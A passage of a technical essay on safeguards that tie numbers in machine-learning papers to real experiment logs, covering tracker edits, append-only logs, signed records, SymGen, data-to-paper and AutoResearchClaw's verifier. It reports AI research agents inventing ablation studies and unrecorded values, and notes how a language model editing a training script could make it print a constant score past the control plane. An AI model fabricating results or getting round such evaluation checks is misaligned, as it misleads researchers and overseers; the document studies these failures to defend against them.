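*Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (Wong, 2026) shows how much a log can omit when it doesn't record failures. In Wong's system, a language model proposes changes to a training script, and a separate program, the *control plane*, decides which changes to keep and records every trial, including crashes. For comparison, Wong ran similar experiments with the failure records switched off. In one, which trained a small language model, all 30 trials failed and the log was empty. In another, on bank marketing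 data, the log omitted 13 of 20 trials. Together, 43 of 50 trials were missing, but this isn't an estimate of what ordinary logs leave out, because Wong chose tasks with different failure rates and the comparison drops failed trials by design.

The most direct way to select results is to filter on them. MLflow's guide to searching includes conditions such as `metrics.accuracy > 0.72`, which are useful for exploring thousands of runs. Suppose the author adds `metrics.test_accuracy > 0.8` to the running example after seeing the results, with the explanation that lower scores indicate failed training. The condition applies equally to both methods, but only the new method's 0.799 falls below it. The script would then render this table:

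| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.812 ± 0.006 |
| New method | 0.827 ± 0.009 |

Every number in it is calculated correctly from real runs, but the conclusion changes. The standard error of the difference falls from about 0.011 to √(0.006²/3 + 0.009²/2), or about 0.007, and the difference rises from 0.006 to 0.0155. A program that prints "better" only when the difference exceeds twice its standard error would now print it.

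In the pipeline above, the missing seed would stop the build unless the author also removed seed 2 from the list of expected runs. If the team keeps the script under version control, that change is visible there. A reader of the PDF would see at most the "2" that `\NewSeeds` prints, and the author could avoid even this by training a fourth seed and listing it in place of the second.

Rounding matters less, but the script should handle it too. The exact mean of 0.821 and 0.834 is 0.8275, which most people would round to 0.828, but Python prints 0.827 because it stores both accuracies as binary fractions that are slightly too small. The script should calculate differences and standard errors from unrounded values and round only when it writes the text.

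### What someone can change after a run

The log itself can be faked. MLflow's REST API lets a client, meaning any program that sends requests to the tracker, create runs and log results to them. The client supplies each metric's value and timestamp, as well as the run's start time, so a few lines of code could create a run dated last month with an accuracy of 0.834 without training anything.

The trackers also allow changes to runs that have finished:

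| Change | MLflow | W&B |
|---|---|---|
| Result | A client can log the metric again with a later timestamp. Ordinary queries return the new value, but the history keeps both. | A client can overwrite the summary. The old summary value is lost, but the history is a separate record. |
| Settings | Parameters stay as first logged. Tags can change. | The config can change. |
| Whole run | Deletion hides the run from default searches. A client can restore it until its permanent removal. | A user can delete the run and has seven days to restore it. |

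W&B's documentation includes a short example that sets the accuracy of an earlier run to 0.9. This has honest uses, such as correcting a summary after finding an error in the evaluation. In the running example, an author could use the same code to change seed 2 from 0.799 to 0.829. A script that reads summaries would then find all three seeds and print 0.828 ± 0.007.

The edit can sometimes be detected. W&B's *What is the difference between .log() and .summary?* explains that tables show the summary, whereas line plots show every value the script logged. The table would show 0.829 for seed 2, but the line plot would still end at 0.799. An export script for W&B should read the history through `scan_history` and stop if it doesn't match the summary. This check doesn't work if the training script wrote the accuracy straight to the summary, because there is no logged value to compare. The MLflow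 script above has similar protection because a second value in the history stops the build.

Deleting the run with the 0.799 is harder to notice, because the filter in the export script can stay unchanged. An auditor can include deleted runs in an MLflow search, but W&B restores only runs deleted within the last seven days. W&B's *Delete runs* includes a script that deletes every run matching a condition. If the user chooses to delete the attached artifacts too, they are permanently lost, even if someone restores the run.

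W&B never lets a new run reuse a deleted run's identifier, so an identifier printed in a paper will never refer to a different run, though the original run may have been edited or be missing.

### A training script that logs a constant

Nobody has to edit the tracker to put a false value in it. This fragment comes at the end of a training script:

```python
try:
    accuracy = evaluate(model, test_set)
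except Exception:
    accuracy = 0.834      # placeholder
mlflow.log_metric("test_accuracy", accuracy)
```

Suppose the evaluation of seed 3 crashes because the GPU runs out of memory. The script catches the error, logs an accuracy of 0.834 and ends normally, so MLflow marks the run as finished. The export script finds six runs with the right seeds and commit, each with exactly one accuracy. It prints 0.818 ± 0.018, with a run identifier for every value.

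The settings in a log can mislead in the same way, because a tracker stores what the script declares. In some of Wong's experiments, a language model repeatedly changed the batch size (the number of training examples per step) in the training file. The log recorded these changes correctly, but they had no effect on training because the system took the batch size from elsewhere.

### Safeguards for the log

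With *append-only* storage, a program can add records but can't alter or remove earlier ones. This prevents the edit from 0.799 to 0.829 and the deletion of seed 2. Wong's control plane works this way. It opens each trial with a marker file and writes exactly one final record before the next trial can start. If the system crashes in between, the marker remains, and the control plane blocks the next trial until the log has a record of the failure. The guarantee covers only changes made through the control plane, so anyone who can edit the log file directly can still change it.

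A *cryptographic hash* makes such edits detectable, because in practice nobody can construct a different file with the same hash. If the team gives the log's hash to an outsider on the day the runs finish, anyone can later check whether the log has changed. The outsider is needed because a team that held the only copy of the hash could edit the log and calculate a new one.

Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, propose an outside signature for this reason. Their tool, K-Veritas, starts the training script and records what it prints, the hashes of the source files and the use of the processor and GPU. It then sends a hash of the complete record to a remote service, which signs it with a key that the author never holds. Keita and Homan state the guarantee as a bound on the probability of a successful forgery:

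Pr[Verify(R\*, σ\*) = 1 and R\* ≠ R] ≤ ε_sig + ε_hash

Here R is the record of what the tool observed, R\* is the record an author presents, and σ\* is the signature that comes with it. The two terms on the right are the chances of breaking the signature scheme and the hash function, both practically zero. The formula shows that the presented record equals the observed one, but not that the observed values are true. If the script printed the constant 0.834, R contains 0.834 and the signature is still valid.

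Keita and Homan also compare the reported work with the recorded hardware activity, so a script that only prints invented numbers looks suspicious. This wouldn't catch the placeholder in the running example, because the GPU did train for two days before the evaluation crashed. The scheme also depends on the recording program running unaltered on the author's own computer, because the service receives only a hash and cannot inspect the record behind it. Keita and Homan acknowledge that an author who controls the operating system can feed the tool false readings. They report no test of how many false results the tool catches.

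*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) shows that an intact record doesn't make a measurement reliable. This preregistered study tested language models as observers, using shared online services to access them. It logged every request and response with hashes, sealed the finished runs and rechecked the seals. Both experiments had clean records but failed the reliability threshold fixed in advance.

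Hashes can still expose a faulty procedure if they cover the right files. Wong compared three ways of informing a language model about earlier trials and predicted how they would rank. The full predicted order appeared in only one of three repetitions. Hashes of the starting files then showed that each condition in that repetition had started from the files left by the previous one, so the result no longer supported the hypothesis.

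A *separate evaluation process* guards against the constant. The training script saves the model's prediction for every test item. A second program, which the training code can't change, compares them with the correct answers and logs the accuracy. If the evaluation of seed 3 crashes, the tracker has no accuracy for that run and the export script stops. Some AI research systems make their evaluation code read-only for the same reason. Wong's control plane provides only part of this separation, because it extracts the score from a run's output. If the training file that the language model may edit also prints the score, the language model could still make it print a constant.

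In *Position*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) propose adding a similar check to peer review. Authors would submit their logs, model output files and evaluation code, and a reviewer would rerun the evaluation. In a small trial with five experienced reviewers, this took about 5 minutes for a short script and 45 minutes to an hour for a longer one, which seems manageable for a conference. CVPR 2026, a large computer vision conference, already accepted optional W&B logs, but used them to study computing costs. Hicsonmez and colleagues note that authors can forge the output files, and that a log check doesn't fully prevent leaked test data or scripts that look up answers by test item identifiers.

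None of this stops an author from choosing among honest runs. To guard against that, the team can *register a run list* before training by depositing the six pairs of method and seed with an outside party, along with the metric, the epoch to report and a rule for crashed runs. The list of expected runs in the export script then has to match the registered one, and anyone who compares them can see if seed 2 is missing. K-Veritas instead counts every run started under it, including failed and interrupted ones. Both measures miss private runs. A team could train ten seeds privately, register the three that did best, and rerun them under full observation.

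## Writing references instead of values: SymGen and data-to-paper

In the running example, a human author writes the macro `\NewMean{}` wherever the result belongs. A language model can do the same, writing the sentence around the result while a program supplies the value. Text that names a stored value instead of stating it is called a *symbolic reference*.

References make it harder to invent a result. Jr. AI Scientist's writing agent could type an accuracy for an ablation study that nobody had run. If it had to write a reference instead, it would need to name a stored result, and the program that looks up the value would find none for that study.

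### SymGen: field names in the text

Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, developed the method for text about structured data in general, such as summaries of basketball games. Their system, SymGen, gives a model the data in JSON and prompts it to write a field's name in double braces wherever a value belongs. The notation comes from Jinja, a template language that programmers often use to fill web pages with data. Older template systems also replaced field names with values, but a person had to write each template and the results tended to sound mechanical. In SymGen, the model writes a new template for every text.

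The data for the running example could look like this:

```json
{"new":      {"mean": 0.818, "sd": 0.018, "best_seed": 0.834, "seeds": 3},
 "baseline": {"mean": 0.812, "sd": 0.006, "best_seed": 0.818, "seeds": 3}}
```

The model produces the symbolic form of the sentence:

```
The new method reaches a mean accuracy of {{ new.mean }} over
{{ new.seeds }} seeds, compared with {{ baseline.mean }} for the baseline.
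```

A parser then looks up each field and produces the rendered form:

> The new method reaches a mean accuracy of 0.818 over 3 seeds, compared with 0.812 for the baseline.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues describe the data as pairs (f, v) of a field and its value. An ordinary model builds its answer from a vocabulary V, while a SymGen model builds it from V ∪ F, where F is the set of field names. The parser then replaces every f with its v but leaves anything from V unchanged. Since V includes digits, the model can still type a number directly, such as "about 0.83".

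Only a prompt instruction to "ALWAYS try to use such references" discourages the model from typing values directly, and no program enforces it. In one published sample output, a biography of a fictional philosopher, GPT-4 used references for the name and the dates of birth and death but typed the year of a grant (1911) and the number of children ("five"). Both typed values are correct, but neither has a recorded source. Even the sample game summary that shows the model the format includes a typed "seven-point win".

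Someone who adapted SymGen for papers could close this gap with the digit check from the MLflow pipeline. The check would run on the symbolic form, where any digit outside the braces was typed directly instead of filled in from a reference. It would also have to cover the text inside the braces, because Jinja accepts `{{ 0.834 }}` and prints the constant.

Missing fields also need stricter treatment. If a model refers to an ablation that nobody ran, SymGen prints "undefined" and continues. That is acceptable in a sports summary, but a pipeline for papers should stop, because a model or person editing the text later might replace "undefined" with a number.

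SymGen has two modes. In the direct mode, the model writes references from the start. In the indirect mode, it first writes ordinary text and then rewrites it with references. The indirect mode uses roughly twice as many tokens and seems riskier for papers, because the model writes each number before identifying its source.

### How accurate the references were

SymGen's most relevant test measured whether references point to the right field. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarise 20 basketball games in the direct mode. The games came from the Rotowire dataset, which averages more than 600 fields per game. Three of the researchers judged every reference in its context. They rated 99.77% of GPT-3.5's references and 99.52% of GPT-4's as correct, and agreed with each other 97.8% of the time.

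For comparison, a simple program searched finished text for values from the data and linked each match to a field. It was right only 35.40% of the time on one model's summaries and 46.10% on another's. It made errors because a value can match more than one field. In the running example, "0.818" matches both the new method's mean and the baseline's best seed, and you can tell which one is meant only from the sentence. Recording a number's source while writing therefore works much better than guessing it later.

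An accuracy above 99% still leaves some errors. If GPT-4's rate carried over to papers, a paper with 200 references would contain about one wrong reference on average. The measure covers only the references a model wrote, so numbers typed directly don't lower it.

References had a mixed effect on the writing. On short biographies, with two examples in the prompt, GPT-4 matched the human-checked comparison texts more closely when it used references (a word-overlap score of 36.83 in the direct mode, against 32.43 for ordinary text). On the basketball games, with one example, using references lowered its score from 9.11 to 7.02. Up to 4% of the texts contained a reference that failed to render. SymGen worked poorly when most of the data was in numbered lists, and better when each value had a descriptive path that included the player's name. A team that exports runs from a tracker should therefore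 prefer `new.mean` to `results[1][0]`.

Jinja can also calculate, so a model can write `{{ new.mean - baseline.mean }}` and leave the subtraction to the parser. This helped on GSM-hard, a set of school maths problems with very large numbers. GPT-4 solved 75% of them with SymGen and 64% when it did the arithmetic in ordinary text. On the original problems, with small numbers, it solved 95% either way.

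References can make comparisons harder. On 32 questions about company finances, without examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5's share of acceptable answers fell from 93.75% to 65.63% when it wrote references instead of values. Most of the broken references involved one awkward field name, but in other answers GPT-3.5 referred to all the right values but named the wrong company as the highest. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suggest that the references made it harder to see which value was highest, presumably because the draft contained names in place of numbers. GPT-4's share fell much less, but the problem matters for papers, where the main claim is often that one method is best.

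A study with 60 participants tested whether references help readers. Each participant judged four game summaries, two of which showed the source of a number when the participant moved the cursor over it. In about half the summaries, the researchers had introduced a misattribution by replacing one reference with another whose value differed by at most 2. Participants were equally good at finding these errors with and without the sources shown, but took 20% less time with them (1.98 minutes instead of 2.50). They also felt slightly more confident, which may be a drawback because they were no more accurate.

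### data-to-paper: a checked link on every result

data-to-paper applies a similar idea to whole research papers and adds the enforcement that SymGen lacks. Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers*, describe a system that starts from an existing dataset and a description of it. In 17 steps, language models choose a hypothesis, write the analysis code, design the tables and write the paper section by section. The platform runs the code itself and stores the output files, which serve as the log.

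The numbers reach the Results section as follows:

1. Before the model writes the section, a program gives every number in the tables and other code output a unique label. The model sees each number as a LaTeX *hypertarget*, a place in the document that a link can point to.
2. The prompt tells the model to wrap every number it writes in a hyperlink with the matching label.
3. A rule-based check goes through the section. It verifies that every number has a link and that the link's target matches the label from step 1. If not, the program returns an error message and the model has to correct the text.
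4. For a number that isn't in the output, such as a difference or a percentage, the model writes `\num(formula, "explanation")`. The numbers inside the formula need links as well. When the paper compiles, a program calculates the value, prints it in the sentence and adds the formula and explanation to an appendix called Notes.
5. If the model needs a number that it doesn't have, the prompt tells it to write "[unknown]". A program looks for this and similar placeholders, and aborts the entire run if it finds one.

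In the running example, the labelled output could look like this, with made-up label names:

```
Mean accuracy, baseline      \hypertarget{R1}{0.812}
Mean accuracy, new method    \hypertarget{R2}{0.818}
Best seed, new method        \hypertarget{R3}{0.834}
```

The model could then write:

```
The new method reaches a mean accuracy of \hyperlink{R2}{0.818}, which is
\num(\hyperlink{R2}{0.818} - \hyperlink{R1}{0.812},
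"difference between the mean accuracies") above the baseline.
```

The reader sees "a mean accuracy of 0.818, which is 0.006 above the baseline". Clicking 0.006 leads to the formula in the Notes, and from there to the table with the two means. The table links to the output file it came from, and that file links to the lines of code that produced it.

The model still types 0.818, and the program checks it against the label. The program renders only 0.006. The check protects against copying errors much as rendering would, because 0.881 with the label R2 would fail. An invented 0.815 would also fail, since no label belongs to it.

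The placeholder gives the model something honest to write when it lacks a value, whereas a prohibition like the one in Jr. AI Scientist only forbids inventing one. Aborting the run loses a lot of time, since a full cycle takes about an hour, but it prevents a later step from guessing the missing value.

Formulas can give inaccurate results when their inputs are rounded. Ifargan and colleagues mention using formulas to calculate odds ratios, which are the exponentials of logistic regression coefficients. If the exact coefficient is 0.3451 but the table shows 0.35, the formula gives 1.42 instead of the correct 1.41. A program that keeps the unrounded value behind each label would avoid this.

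The preprint describes the check only for the Results section. The system writes the final abstract, introduction and discussion afterwards, so numbers in those sections may not be checked in the same way. The model also writes the code for the analysis and the tables. If its table code puts the best seed's accuracy in a row labelled "mean accuracy", a sentence citing that number will have a valid link, and a reader who follows it to the table will see the same wrong label. A careful reader could still find the mistake by following the links back to the faulty line of code.

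### Trials that predate the links

Ifargan and colleagues tested data-to-paper on public datasets with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and checked the resulting papers by hand. In the open-goal trials, the system chose its own research question. In the fixed-goal trials, it received the question from a study published after the models' training data ended, so the models could not recall the findings.

| Task | Papers | Papers with errors | Nature of the errors |
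|---|---|---|---|
| Open goal: survey of 253,680 people on diabetes and health | 5 | 1 | Conclusions beyond what the data could support |
| Open goal: Twitter links between members of the US Congress | 5 | 1 | Faulty analysis, with an unfounded claim about party affiliation |
| Fixed goal: effect of a new treatment guideline on newborns | 10 | 2 | Wrong interpretation of a correct analysis |
| Fixed goal: models of breathing-tube depth in children, original broad goal | 10 | 9 | Mostly errors in a long, multi-step analysis |
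| The same goal with fewer models to compare (two versions) | 10 each | 1 to 2 each | Similar errors |

In all ten open-goal papers, the tables matched the output of the analysis. Two of these papers had major errors, but the errors were in the analysis or the conclusions. In the newborn study, all ten papers also reproduced the analysis correctly, but two misinterpreted it, and in one of those the mistake affected the overall conclusion.

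These rates don't measure the effect of the links, because Ifargan and colleagues produced the manuscripts before they added the linking feature. They released a few linked manuscripts as demonstrations but didn't compare error rates with and without links. The links would probably have made little difference here, because a link can't correct a faulty analysis, and none of the errors in the open-goal papers came from a number that changed between the output and the table.

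The samples are also small. With 2 errors in 10 papers, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The human team influenced the conditions by refining the dataset descriptions and fixed research goals in pilot runs, and by restarting one health survey run three times because the chosen topic was too close to earlier ones. Vaguer descriptions led to more errors. The models are now several generations old, so the 90% failure rate on the broad goal is weak evidence of what current models can do.

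The journal version, by Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues (*NEJM AI*, December 2024), reports the same results and adds a harder test. The new dataset recorded coronavirus infections among healthcare workers in two files, with time intervals of uneven length. Without human help, the system incorrectly merged the files or combined the intervals, which distorted the data. It produced a sound paper when a human reviewer gave it about 15 short comments.

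The explanation of the failures also changed. The preprint attributed the fundamental errors to hallucination, whereas the journal version attributes most failures to data handling and statistics and mentions only one nonsensical statement. The later explanation fits the evidence better. It also means the most common errors in these trials were invalid measurements, which no method of copying numbers into a paper can prevent.

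Development seems to have slowed since then. A catalogue entry for the project, *data to paper*, dates the last code update to July 2025.

### Valid links to the wrong numbers

A reference guarantees that a value exists, but the model still decides which value goes where. Each of the following claims could pass a check that looks only at links and arithmetic:

| Claim in the paper | What the model referred to | Fault |
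|---|---|---|
| "a mean accuracy of 0.834" | `R3` | 0.834 is the best seed. |
| "a gain of 0.022 in mean accuracy" | `R3 - R1` | The formula subtracts the baseline's mean from the new method's best seed. |
| "a gain of 0.7 percentage points" | `100 * (R2 - R1) / R1` | This is the relative gain in per cent. The gain in percentage points is 0.6. |
| "a standard error of 0.019" | square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations | The formula doesn't divide by the number of seeds. The correct value is 0.011. |

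data-to-paper makes these mistakes easier to find, because a reader can click on 0.022 and see the formula. The explanation next to it is less reliable as a safeguard, since the model that chose the wrong inputs also wrote the explanation. It might well say "difference between the mean accuracies" for `R3 - R1`. SymGen's study with readers is a further reason for caution, because showing the source of each number didn't help participants find more errors of this kind.

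Such a mistake occurs in SymGen's sample biography, where the philosopher "studied at" `{{ data.name }}` followed by text-splitting code, so in the rendered sentence Helmut Kaiser studied at Helmut Kaiser. This error is obvious because a person's name can't be a university. A wrong accuracy is harder to notice because every candidate is a number between 0 and 1, and 0.834 looks as reasonable as 0.818. In another published example, the model added 1 to a correct value inside the braces, and the parser did the addition as written.

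For comparison, *Provenance Before Prose* (2026) includes a hybrid template that divides the work the same way, with a model selecting the values and a program printing them.

### References that are right by coincidence

A wrong reference can also produce the right number. The new method's mean and the baseline's best seed are both 0.818, so the sentence "The new method reaches a mean accuracy of `{{ baseline.best_seed }}`" renders correctly. The error appears only when the data change. If a bug fix lowers the new method's mean to 0.810 but doesn't change the baseline, the sentence will still show 0.818, the kind of stale value that references are supposed to prevent.

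*AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents* (Piscitelli, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that takes a finished text and its data, and replaces phrases with expressions in Fluid, a programming language that records which data each result depends on. A model proposes an expression, and a program runs it and checks that it reproduces the original phrase. If it doesn't, the model tries again. If the attempts keep giving a different value, the original number may be wrong, and the author can correct the text.

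In tests with GPT-4o on tables and descriptions from scientific papers, the tool produced correct expressions in 74.9% of cases when the model could see the phrase it had to reproduce, and in 57.1% when it couldn't. The model succeeded on 97% of phrases that required finding a minimum or maximum and 77.3% of simple lookups, but on only 20% of differences and none of the rankings.

Piscitelli and colleagues then changed the data by hand and ran the expressions again. Of 300 test runs, 121 contained at least one expression that failed after a change, although 42 of those runs still succeeded in the end. In one case, the model had to retrieve the running time of a system called LSTM but referred to a different row, LSTM2, a mistake that was not visible with the original data.

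A paper pipeline could use the same test before submission. In the running example, a script would temporarily set `new.mean` to 0.700, render the paper again and list every number that changed. If the sentence about the new method's mean still shows 0.818, its reference is wrong. Someone has to decide which sentences should change, and Piscitelli and colleagues wrote those expectations by hand. So far they have used the test only to evaluate their tool, but they plan to generate such tests automatically.

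Their expressions cover some words as well as numbers, so a phrase such as "better than" changes to "worse than" if the results reverse. Qualifiers are more difficult because they depend on context. The tool's own model solution describes one system's accuracies as "significantly" better than another's. An expression generates "better", but "significantly" is ordinary text and would stay even if the difference shrank to almost nothing.

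## A register of permitted numbers: AutoResearchClaw

SymGen and data-to-paper both require the model to add special notation to its numbers. Alternatively, the model can type numbers as usual, and a program can compare each one with a list of the values that the runs produced. AutoResearchClaw, an open-source AI research system from May 2026, uses such a list. In its 23-stage pipeline, language models propose hypotheses, write the experiment code, analyse the results and write the paper (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, *AutoResearchClaw*, 2026).

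### From the runs to the finished paper

The numbers reach the paper in six steps:

1. When the experiments finish, a program collects their results in a *register* of permitted values. For each experimental condition, such as the baseline or the new method, the register holds the mean, the standard deviation and the result of every seed.
2. If the experiments produced no usable metric, the system refuses to draft a paper.
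3. A program builds LaTeX tables from the register alone and places them in the writing model's prompt. The model can read the register but can't change it.
4. The model writes the paper, other models review it, and the writing model revises it.
5. A program called the verifier extracts every number from the text and looks for it among the register's entries for the same condition.
6. If a number in the abstract, the experiments section or the results section has no match, the verifier rejects the whole document. In other sections, it replaces the number with a visible placeholder.

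The model receives the prepared tables in its prompt but still writes the final text, so it could change a cell while copying a table or add a number that no table contains. The guarantee therefore depends on the verifier finding every number and matching it correctly.

AutoResearchClaw sensibly checks the numbers after the revision. In Jr. AI Scientist, the writing agent invented ablation studies while responding to reviewers, and the same invention would fail AutoResearchClaw's check in step 5.

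The refusal in step 2 keeps the system from writing a results section without results. Liu and colleagues ran the system on 10 topics in seven modes with different amounts of human guidance. Thirteen of the 70 runs produced no valid paper, and 11 of those stopped at the drafting stage. The causes included missing software packages, datasets that wouldn't load and experiments too large for the time budget. They want to replace the refusal with a draft that states the cause in its header and limitations. This seems risky, because a model would then have to write a paper around missing results.

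The refusal also doesn't catch every case. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes SAGE, a system built on top of AutoResearchClaw, and uses the original as a baseline. Across 12 topics, the baseline produced 6 papers but measured something relevant to the research question in only 5, so at least one paper had no relevant measurement behind it.

### Checks on the code and the measurement

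A register passes on any error in the log, so AutoResearchClaw also restricts the experiment code. Before a run starts, a *static check* inspects the code, without executing it, for hard-coded metric values and for ablations with identical implementations. In the running example, a variant "without component A" might accidentally run the same code as the full method. It would also score 0.818, and component A would appear to have no effect.

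The code runs in a container, which has network access while it installs software and downloads data. By default, the system cuts the connection before the experiment starts, so the script can't download published results and present them as its own. The code could still fetch them during the data download, and a user can set the network to stay on.

Scripts report their results through a *read-only evaluation harness*, a small module with functions such as `report_metric()` that the experiment code can call but can't rewrite. This prevents the script from changing how results are logged, but the script still appears to supply the values. If so, the harness, unlike a separate evaluation process, would record the constant 0.834 from seed 3's error handler like any other result, unless the static check caught it first. Liu and colleagues don't report how many hard-coded values the static check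 finds.

AutoResearchClaw reports one run in which a bad experiment passed verification. The experiment compared eight methods of *cross-validation*, which estimates a model's accuracy by repeatedly holding back part of the data. All eight showed zero bias and zero variance. A checker flagged the identical conditions, but the run continued, and the verifier accepted the zeros because they were in the log. The resulting paper scored 4 out of 10, below the acceptance threshold of 5.

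As a further safeguard against such results, the instructions for writing code call for the script to run a small pilot first and adjust the task's difficulty if all conditions score the same. This can make an uninformative experiment useful, but it also favours tasks on which the methods differ, so a reader should know if the task was chosen that way.

### What happened without verification

Liu and colleagues tested the system's components by removing them and running the system on 10 machine learning topics without human guidance. They ran each version three times per topic, kept the highest-scoring paper, and audited the selected papers by hand for fabrication.

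| | Full system | Without verification |
|---|---|---|
| Completed papers | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mean quality, from 1 to 10 | 5.62 | 5.48 |
| Papers scoring 5 or more | 3 | 5 |
| Fabrication in the manual audit | No | Yes |

Three of the five accepted papers in the right-hand column contained values that appeared in no measurement record. That leaves two accepted papers without such values, compared with three from the full system. The scores in the cross-validation example come from the pipeline's own quality gate, a late stage that may also have graded the papers here. A grader that doesn't compare a paper with its log can easily give a high score to a paper with invented results.

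The audit is the only experiment in the study that measures fabrication directly, but it is small. The rise from three accepted papers to five could easily be chance. Three out of five is also a poor estimate of how often the system fabricates, because it covers only accepted papers, each the best of three attempts. If invented results raise a paper's score, this selection makes them more common among the accepted papers.

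The test removed the whole register, so it can't separate the effect of the prepared tables from that of the later check. The tables alone might have prevented some of the three cases, since Miyai and colleagues found that Jr. AI Scientist fabricated less when it had complete, readable results. Planting false numbers in finished drafts would show how many of them the verifier catches and how many correct numbers it rejects. Liu and colleagues report no such test.

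The comparison with other systems gives only indirect evidence of the register's effect. On 25 topics, AutoResearchClaw without human guidance scored 0.442 out of 1 for its analysis of results, and AI Scientist v2 scored 0.261. The graders, two AI agents, deducted heavily for numbers they couldn't trace to an output file. But they also graded the conclusions and the stated limitations, and the two systems differ in much more than the register.

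### The running example against the register

For the running example, the register would contain these values:

```
baseline      mean 0.812   sd 0.006   seeds 0.812  0.806  0.818
new method    mean 0.818   sd 0.018   seeds 0.821  0.799  0.834
```

Suppose the verifier requires an exact match within the condition. It would treat these claims in the results section as follows:

| Claim | Verdict | Is the claim true? |
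|---|---|---|
| The new method has a mean accuracy of 0.818. | Accepted | Yes |
| The new method has a mean accuracy of 0.881. | Rejected | No |
| Without component A, accuracy is 0.815. | Rejected, as the register has no such condition | No |
| The new method has a mean accuracy of 0.834. | Accepted, because seed 3 scored 0.834 | No |
| The new method is 0.006 more accurate than the baseline. | Depends on the condition | Yes |
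| The new method is significantly better, at 0.818. | Accepted | No |

The register handles the copying error and the invented ablation well. It fails on 0.834 because the best seed and the mean belong to the same condition. To catch this misattribution, the verifier would also have to identify which statistic the sentence describes and compare the number only with the stored mean.

The 0.006 is harder to deal with because it is the difference between two means, so the register has no entry for it. If the verifier assigns the sentence to the new method, it finds no match and rejects a paper for a correct statement. If it assigns the sentence to the baseline, it finds the standard deviation, which also happens to be 0.006, and accepts the claim for the wrong reason. Suppose a bug fix then lowers the new method's mean to 0.810. The new method is now 0.002 worse than the baseline, but the old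 sentence still passes as long as the baseline's standard deviation is unchanged. data-to-paper's checked formulas avoid this problem because a program calculates the difference from two named values.

The last claim in the table contains a correct number, but "significantly" is false. The verifier accepts the claim because it compares only numbers. Ma and colleagues found real cases of this in SAGE. Its main results generally came from real runs, but the text around them sometimes named libraries, datasets or statistical tests that the code never used. One paper named Friedman-1, an artificial dataset, when the experiment had used California Housing, a dataset of house prices. AutoResearchClaw has the same weakness. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) found that the method section matched the code in only 3 of AutoResearchClaw's 15 papers.

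### When the check removes correct numbers

A strict verifier can make a paper worse if it rejects correct numbers. In SAGE, a program compares every number in a table with SAGE's own register. It replaces any number it can't match with three dashes, even if the number is correct, rather than rejecting the document. It doesn't change the prose, so the text and tables can disagree. One paper gave a standard deviation of 0.0002 in the text, but the corresponding table cell was blank.

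The program also misread the commas in large numbers, so 13,365,000 became "13,---,000". Ma and colleagues found 24 such errors in one paper and fixed the bug. A language model reviewed eight SAGE papers by the standards of a major conference and gave them an average score of 2.25 out of 10. All eight had blank or incomplete tables, but their experiments were often narrow as well, so the blanks explain only part of the low score.

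AutoResearchClaw's rejection rule prevents this disagreement between the tables and the text of the results section because it checks both. However, a single correct but unlisted number can block a whole paper. A team could avoid many false rejections by listing more values, such as every difference between two conditions, but each new entry also makes a wrong number more likely to match a listed value.

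### Why a longer list protects less

Suppose a wrong accuracy is equally likely to be any of the 200 three-decimal values from 0.700 to 0.899, and the register's k accuracies are scattered at random over the same range. The chance that the wrong value matches at least one entry is

P = 1 − (1 − 1/200)^k

With the six different accuracies in the running example, this chance is about 3%. It rises to 26% with 60 entries and 95% with 600. Real accuracies and plausible wrong ones both tend to cluster, so the actual risk may well be higher.

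Large experiments quickly reach such sizes. One SAGE run expanded to 216 conditions. If each had a single mean in this range, a wrong value would have a 66% chance of matching one of them. Listing the difference between every pair of conditions would add 216 × 215 / 2 = 23,220 entries, enough to match almost any small difference a model might hallucinate.

Matching by condition removes much of this risk. The verifier compares a claim about the new method only with that method's mean and three seed scores, so the chance of an accidental match is about 2%, however many other conditions the register holds. Matching by condition also catches some swapped results. If the model swaps the two means, 0.812 appears in the new method's row, where it matches nothing. The baseline's row would pass on its own with 0.818, because one of the baseline's seeds scored 0.818.

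This repair works only if the verifier can tell which condition a number belongs to, which is easy in a table with labelled rows but difficult in a sentence that compares two methods. The list for one condition can also get long, since a run may log several metrics on several datasets after every epoch.

SAGE's register shows how much a few additions can weaken the check. Besides the measured values, it includes rounded versions, percentages and certain arithmetic combinations. It also accepts any number within 1% of an entry, to allow for rounding. In the running example, that tolerance alone would admit every three-decimal accuracy from 0.792 to 0.842. Matching by condition would barely help, because only 0.807, 0.808 and 0.809 in that range would fail for the new method. The two methods' means differ by less than 1%, so the tolerance is wider than the effect the paper is about. It would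 even admit 0.828, the new method's mean without its weakest seed.

Rounding doesn't need a tolerance this wide. The verifier can round each stored value to the number of decimal places the paper reports and require an exact match.

A team can also shorten the list by including only the final version of the experiment. SAGE similarly builds its register from the best experiment summary. This excludes values from abandoned attempts, but it also makes selective reporting harder to see. AutoResearchClaw may refine an experiment up to ten times when its results are weak. If the register covers only the best attempt, every number in the paper can pass the check even if the paper never mentions the other attempts. The paper would need a separate record of every attempt and its score.

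## Fixing the findings before the prose is written: claim-locked reporting

A model limited to a register of permitted numbers can still choose the wrong one, for example by reporting the best seed's 0.834 as the mean. *Provenance Before Prose*, a study from August 2026, separates choosing a result from printing it and lets the model do neither. In its method, *claim-locked reporting*, programs decide which findings a report contains before a language model writes anything. They also fix each finding's source, numbers, direction and permitted strength of wording. The model writes only the text that connects the findings.

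This list includes direction because a report can get it wrong even when every number is right. In one of the study's examples, a drug trial found a decrease, but a language model reported an increase alongside the trial's actual figures. A check that compares only numbers would miss this error, called an *inverted effect direction*.

### Three levels of control

The study compares seven ways of turning a record of statistical results into a report. They fall into three levels:

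| Level | The pipeline fixes | The model decides | What can still go wrong in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Instructions, output format or evidence to cite | Findings, numbers, direction and wording | The model types 0.881 for 0.818. |
| Slots | A template and the way it prints values | What goes into each slot | The model puts the best seed's 0.834 in the slot for accuracy. |
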